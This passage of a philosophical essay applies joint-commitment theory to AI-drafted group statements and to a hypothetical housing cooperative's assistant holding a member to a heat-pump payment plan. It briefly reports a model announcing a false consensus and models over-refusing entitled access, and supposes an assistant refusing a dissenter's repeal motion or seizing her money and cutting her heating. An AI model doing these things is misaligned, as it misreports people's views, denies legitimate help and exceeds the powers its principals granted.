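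*Habermolt* (2026) goes further than the Habermas Machine by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so that people don't have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, as they still do with AI mediation. Flechtner examined 1,320 discussions, each among five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were polite and gave reasons, but on his measure their views began only about a third as far apart as those of human participants. In a small pilot, he gave agents value profiles based on people's survey answers. Their views then began further apart than people's did, but deliberation did not improve their score on his test. A representative that starts with a dissenter's opinion may therefore not defend or revise it as she would.

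### What a participant who rejects the statement has agreed to

Someone who ranks statement A above statement B has indicated only that she likes A better, and she may reject both. Unlike Roz, who said "Yes, indeed," she has not expressed readiness to let the statement stand as the group's view.

A high rating looks more like assent, but the experiment asked participants whether they personally agreed with the statement. Someone can let a group's view stand without holding it, as Roz did, and a participant may agree with every word of a statement but still object to anyone issuing it in her name. The participants also wrote and voted in private, so they probably did not have common knowledge of each other's readiness to commit.

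The machine's predictions count for even less, because a member has not done anything when a model correctly predicts that she would rank a statement first. In the experiment, the predictions only determined which statements people saw. If an AI representative also did the ranking, the group would need some other evidence that the member had authorised it to commit her.

So the participants in the experiment probably made no joint commitment to the winning statement. They had agreed to take part in a study, and anyone who rejected the statement could deny the next day that it was her view or the group's.

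A real group could agree beforehand that whichever statement wins will stand as its view. This would be a non-basic commitment, like the one that let Rex set his group's goals, and it would include even a member who ranked the winning statement last. In the 2026 paper, however, Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's outputs as proposals, which participants may criticise and then approve or reject. A group that used the machine this way would commit itself, if at all, by approving a proposal.

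A statement's wording also affects what a member has approved. Approving "We believe that the voting age should be 16" commits her to that view as part of the group, whereas approving "We agree that young people should have more say, but disagree about the voting age" does not. The 2024 paper adds that someone may endorse a statement she doesn't agree with because it seems the outcome of a fair process. Her endorsement then shows that she thought the process seemed fair, and quoting it later as proof that she held the view would be misleading.

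### A housing cooperative's assistant

The 2026 paper suggests that some of the most practical uses for this technology may be in bodies such as school boards and neighbourhood associations. Suppose 30 households own their building through a cooperative, which has an AI assistant that answers questions, keeps the records, collects monthly charges and controls the heating.

In March the assistant gathers the members' opinions on their old gas boiler and drafts a statement, which they criticise and rank: "We believe that the building should stop burning gas, and each household will pay £50 a month for ten years towards a heat pump." A general meeting adopts it by 21 votes to 9. The rules, which every member accepted on joining, let a majority decide on building works. The cooperative then takes out an interest-free loan of £180,000, which the payments will exactly cover.

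Leila voted in favour. By October she thinks the money should have gone on insulation and tells the assistant she no longer supports the policy. So far she has only dissented. If she stops paying, she will breach the commitment. The assistant could respond in four ways.

The assistant could report the group's view and record Leila's dissent. If a local newspaper asks about the heat pump, it can answer that the cooperative adopted the plan by 21 votes to 9 and that some members oppose it. If Leila wants her name and reasons included, it can add them, which separates her view from the group's, as a member does by saying "I personally" when she speaks for herself. It should not claim that all the members believe the building should stop burning gas.

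*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways an AI can help junior members who disagree with their seniors. When the AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. When it also paraphrased and posted their private messages, they wrote more but felt less safe and less influential. They also felt less ownership of what the AI had written for them, and seniors often discounted its messages. The cooperative's assistant would therefore probably do better to record Leila's objection in her own words.

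**It could remind her of what she agreed to.** If Leila asks to stop her payments, the assistant can show her the resolution, her vote and the repayment schedule. She may have forgotten that the payments were for ten years. The reminder has to be accurate about what she did. Her vote at the meeting is evidence that she accepted the plan, but a high ranking during drafting would not be.

An assistant's reminder to a member can turn into a rebuke. "You voted for this in March" informs her, but saying "You are letting your neighbours down" requires the standing to rebuke her, which the assistant may not have. If her neighbour Tom wants to complain, the assistant can pass on his message under his name.

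**It could refuse her requests that conflict with the policy.** Whether it should depends on the request. If she tells the assistant to mark her debt as cancelled, it should refuse, because she cannot release herself from what she owes the other households. It should help her with a motion to repeal the policy, because the cooperative can reverse the policy by another vote, and an assistant that helped only the policy's supporters would make that harder. It should also help her write to the newspaper in her own name, but not in the cooperative's.

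**It could act against her to enforce the policy.** The assistant might take the £50 from her account after she had told it to stop, or turn down her heating until she paid. Even if her neighbours have the standing to demand the money, they would need a further power to seize it, either from the law or from rules that Leila had accepted. The assistant could have no more power than the neighbours gave it.

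### Whose instructions does the assistant follow?

An assistant may confuse the group with whoever set it up. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that come to involve other people. Such an assistant may apply one person's permissions to others, or treat what a bystander says as an instruction from its user. If the cooperative's secretary installed the assistant, it might treat his view of Leila's duties as the cooperative's.

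Researchers have also tested models that serve several people at once. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) + … + *w*<sub>*N*</sub>*U*<sub>*N*</sub>(*a*)

within the limits of an explicit policy. *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) measures how well the action serves person *i*, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the priority that person has. Someone outside the model has to set these priorities. If all 30 households count equally and the sum is all that matters, 29 who gain a little from Leila's payment can outweigh her even if it costs her a great deal. The limits in the policy would have to protect her.

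Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on simpler versions of the problem. In one test, people gave conflicting instructions and the model had to follow whoever had more authority. Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when people disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent. In another test, the model had to find a meeting time that suited everyone. The best model succeeded in 80.1 per cent of cases, and Llama-3-70B once announced a consensus although one participant had explicitly said that the time did not suit them.

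In a third test, on access to confidential information, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the information but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. The test did not cover dissent, but an assistant told to uphold the policy might similarly refuse to help Leila with her motion.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the ranks in their tests as a recommendation. They think an assistant should use an explicit policy on matters such as ownership, delegation and consent to determine a person's authority, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. A cooperative needs such a policy more than most companies do, because its members are equals, so the assistant cannot settle a dispute by seniority.

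### The case for holding Leila to the policy

The other households have relied on her. They took on a ten-year loan because 30 households had promised to pay, and some may have bought electric cookers in preparation. Blackmun argued that strikers should be able to hold one another to a promise on which they had all risked their wages. Applying this to an assistant extends his argument, but the households rely on her in much the same way whether a treasurer or a program collects the money.

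Leila also gains from the heat pump whether or not she pays. If only she stops paying, the other 29 households must each pay about £51.72 a month, an increase they would hardly notice. If ten households stop, the remaining 20 must each pay £75. Each household may be tempted to reason that its own £50 makes little difference, as Ana could about the strike. An assistant that treated every household alike would assure each of them that the rest were paying. The treasurer would also not have to choose between pursuing a friend and letting her off.

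Finally, Leila accepted the procedure. She joined a cooperative in which a majority decides on building works, had the chance to criticise the draft, and voted for it. Gilbert would say that she is still committed to the plan even though she has changed her mind, and that the nine who voted against it are committed too. The case for holding those nine to the plan is weaker in one respect, because they never led anyone to think they favoured it. But they did lead the others to expect that they would accept the result of a vote.

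These arguments support collecting the money but not stopping Leila from criticising the heat pump, because the loan depends on her payments, not her opinion.

### The case against

Some groups will have much weaker evidence of agreement than Leila's vote. Suppose the cooperative's committee had treated the ranking as the decision and never held a vote. Leila would have expressed only a preference among drafts, but the assistant would be holding her to a commitment she never expressed readiness to make. In the experiments, critiques gave minorities extra weight, which shows that their views influenced the text but not that they consented to it.

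The adopted statement also combines a plan with a view. Leila may accept that she owes £50 a month and still reject "We believe that the building should stop burning gas". If the assistant repeats that sentence to every caller, many of them will assume she believes it. Under Gilbert's theory, the group can state its view without her personal agreement, but she can correct a misunderstanding about herself only if she hears of it, and the assistant may answer hundreds of questions without her knowing. The cooperative could avoid much of this problem by adopting only the plan.

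Software can also enforce a rule more persistently than neighbours do. A treasurer may wait a week before mentioning a late payment, or decide it isn't worth a quarrel, while an assistant can send a message every morning for ten years at almost no cost. If the members adopted the policy expecting people to enforce it with ordinary tact, that expectation could be a background understanding in Gilbert's sense, in which case handing enforcement to the assistant would change the terms. The members would then need to agree to the change, and a majority vote would be enough only if they had authorised the majority to decide such things.

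The assistant's standing to rebuke is doubtful too, because it is not a party to the commitment. It drafted the statement, but it did not commit to paying for the heat pump and nobody owes it £50. It resembles the passer-by who sees Larry put down his brush. The members could appoint it to make demands for them, as a landlord appoints an agent to collect the rent, and its demands would then be theirs. It is less plausible that they could appoint it to resent what Leila has done.

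The members would also have to decide who can release Leila from paying. Suppose she loses her job in November. Her neighbours might well be morally obliged not to press her for the money, as Brian was obliged not to rebuke guests who stayed at home in a storm. The assistant has no claim to give up. Wei and colleagues' tests also showed that models often mistake who may cancel a commitment. If the assistant collects payments, it needs an instruction to stop when a member reports hardship and to refer her case to people who can release her.
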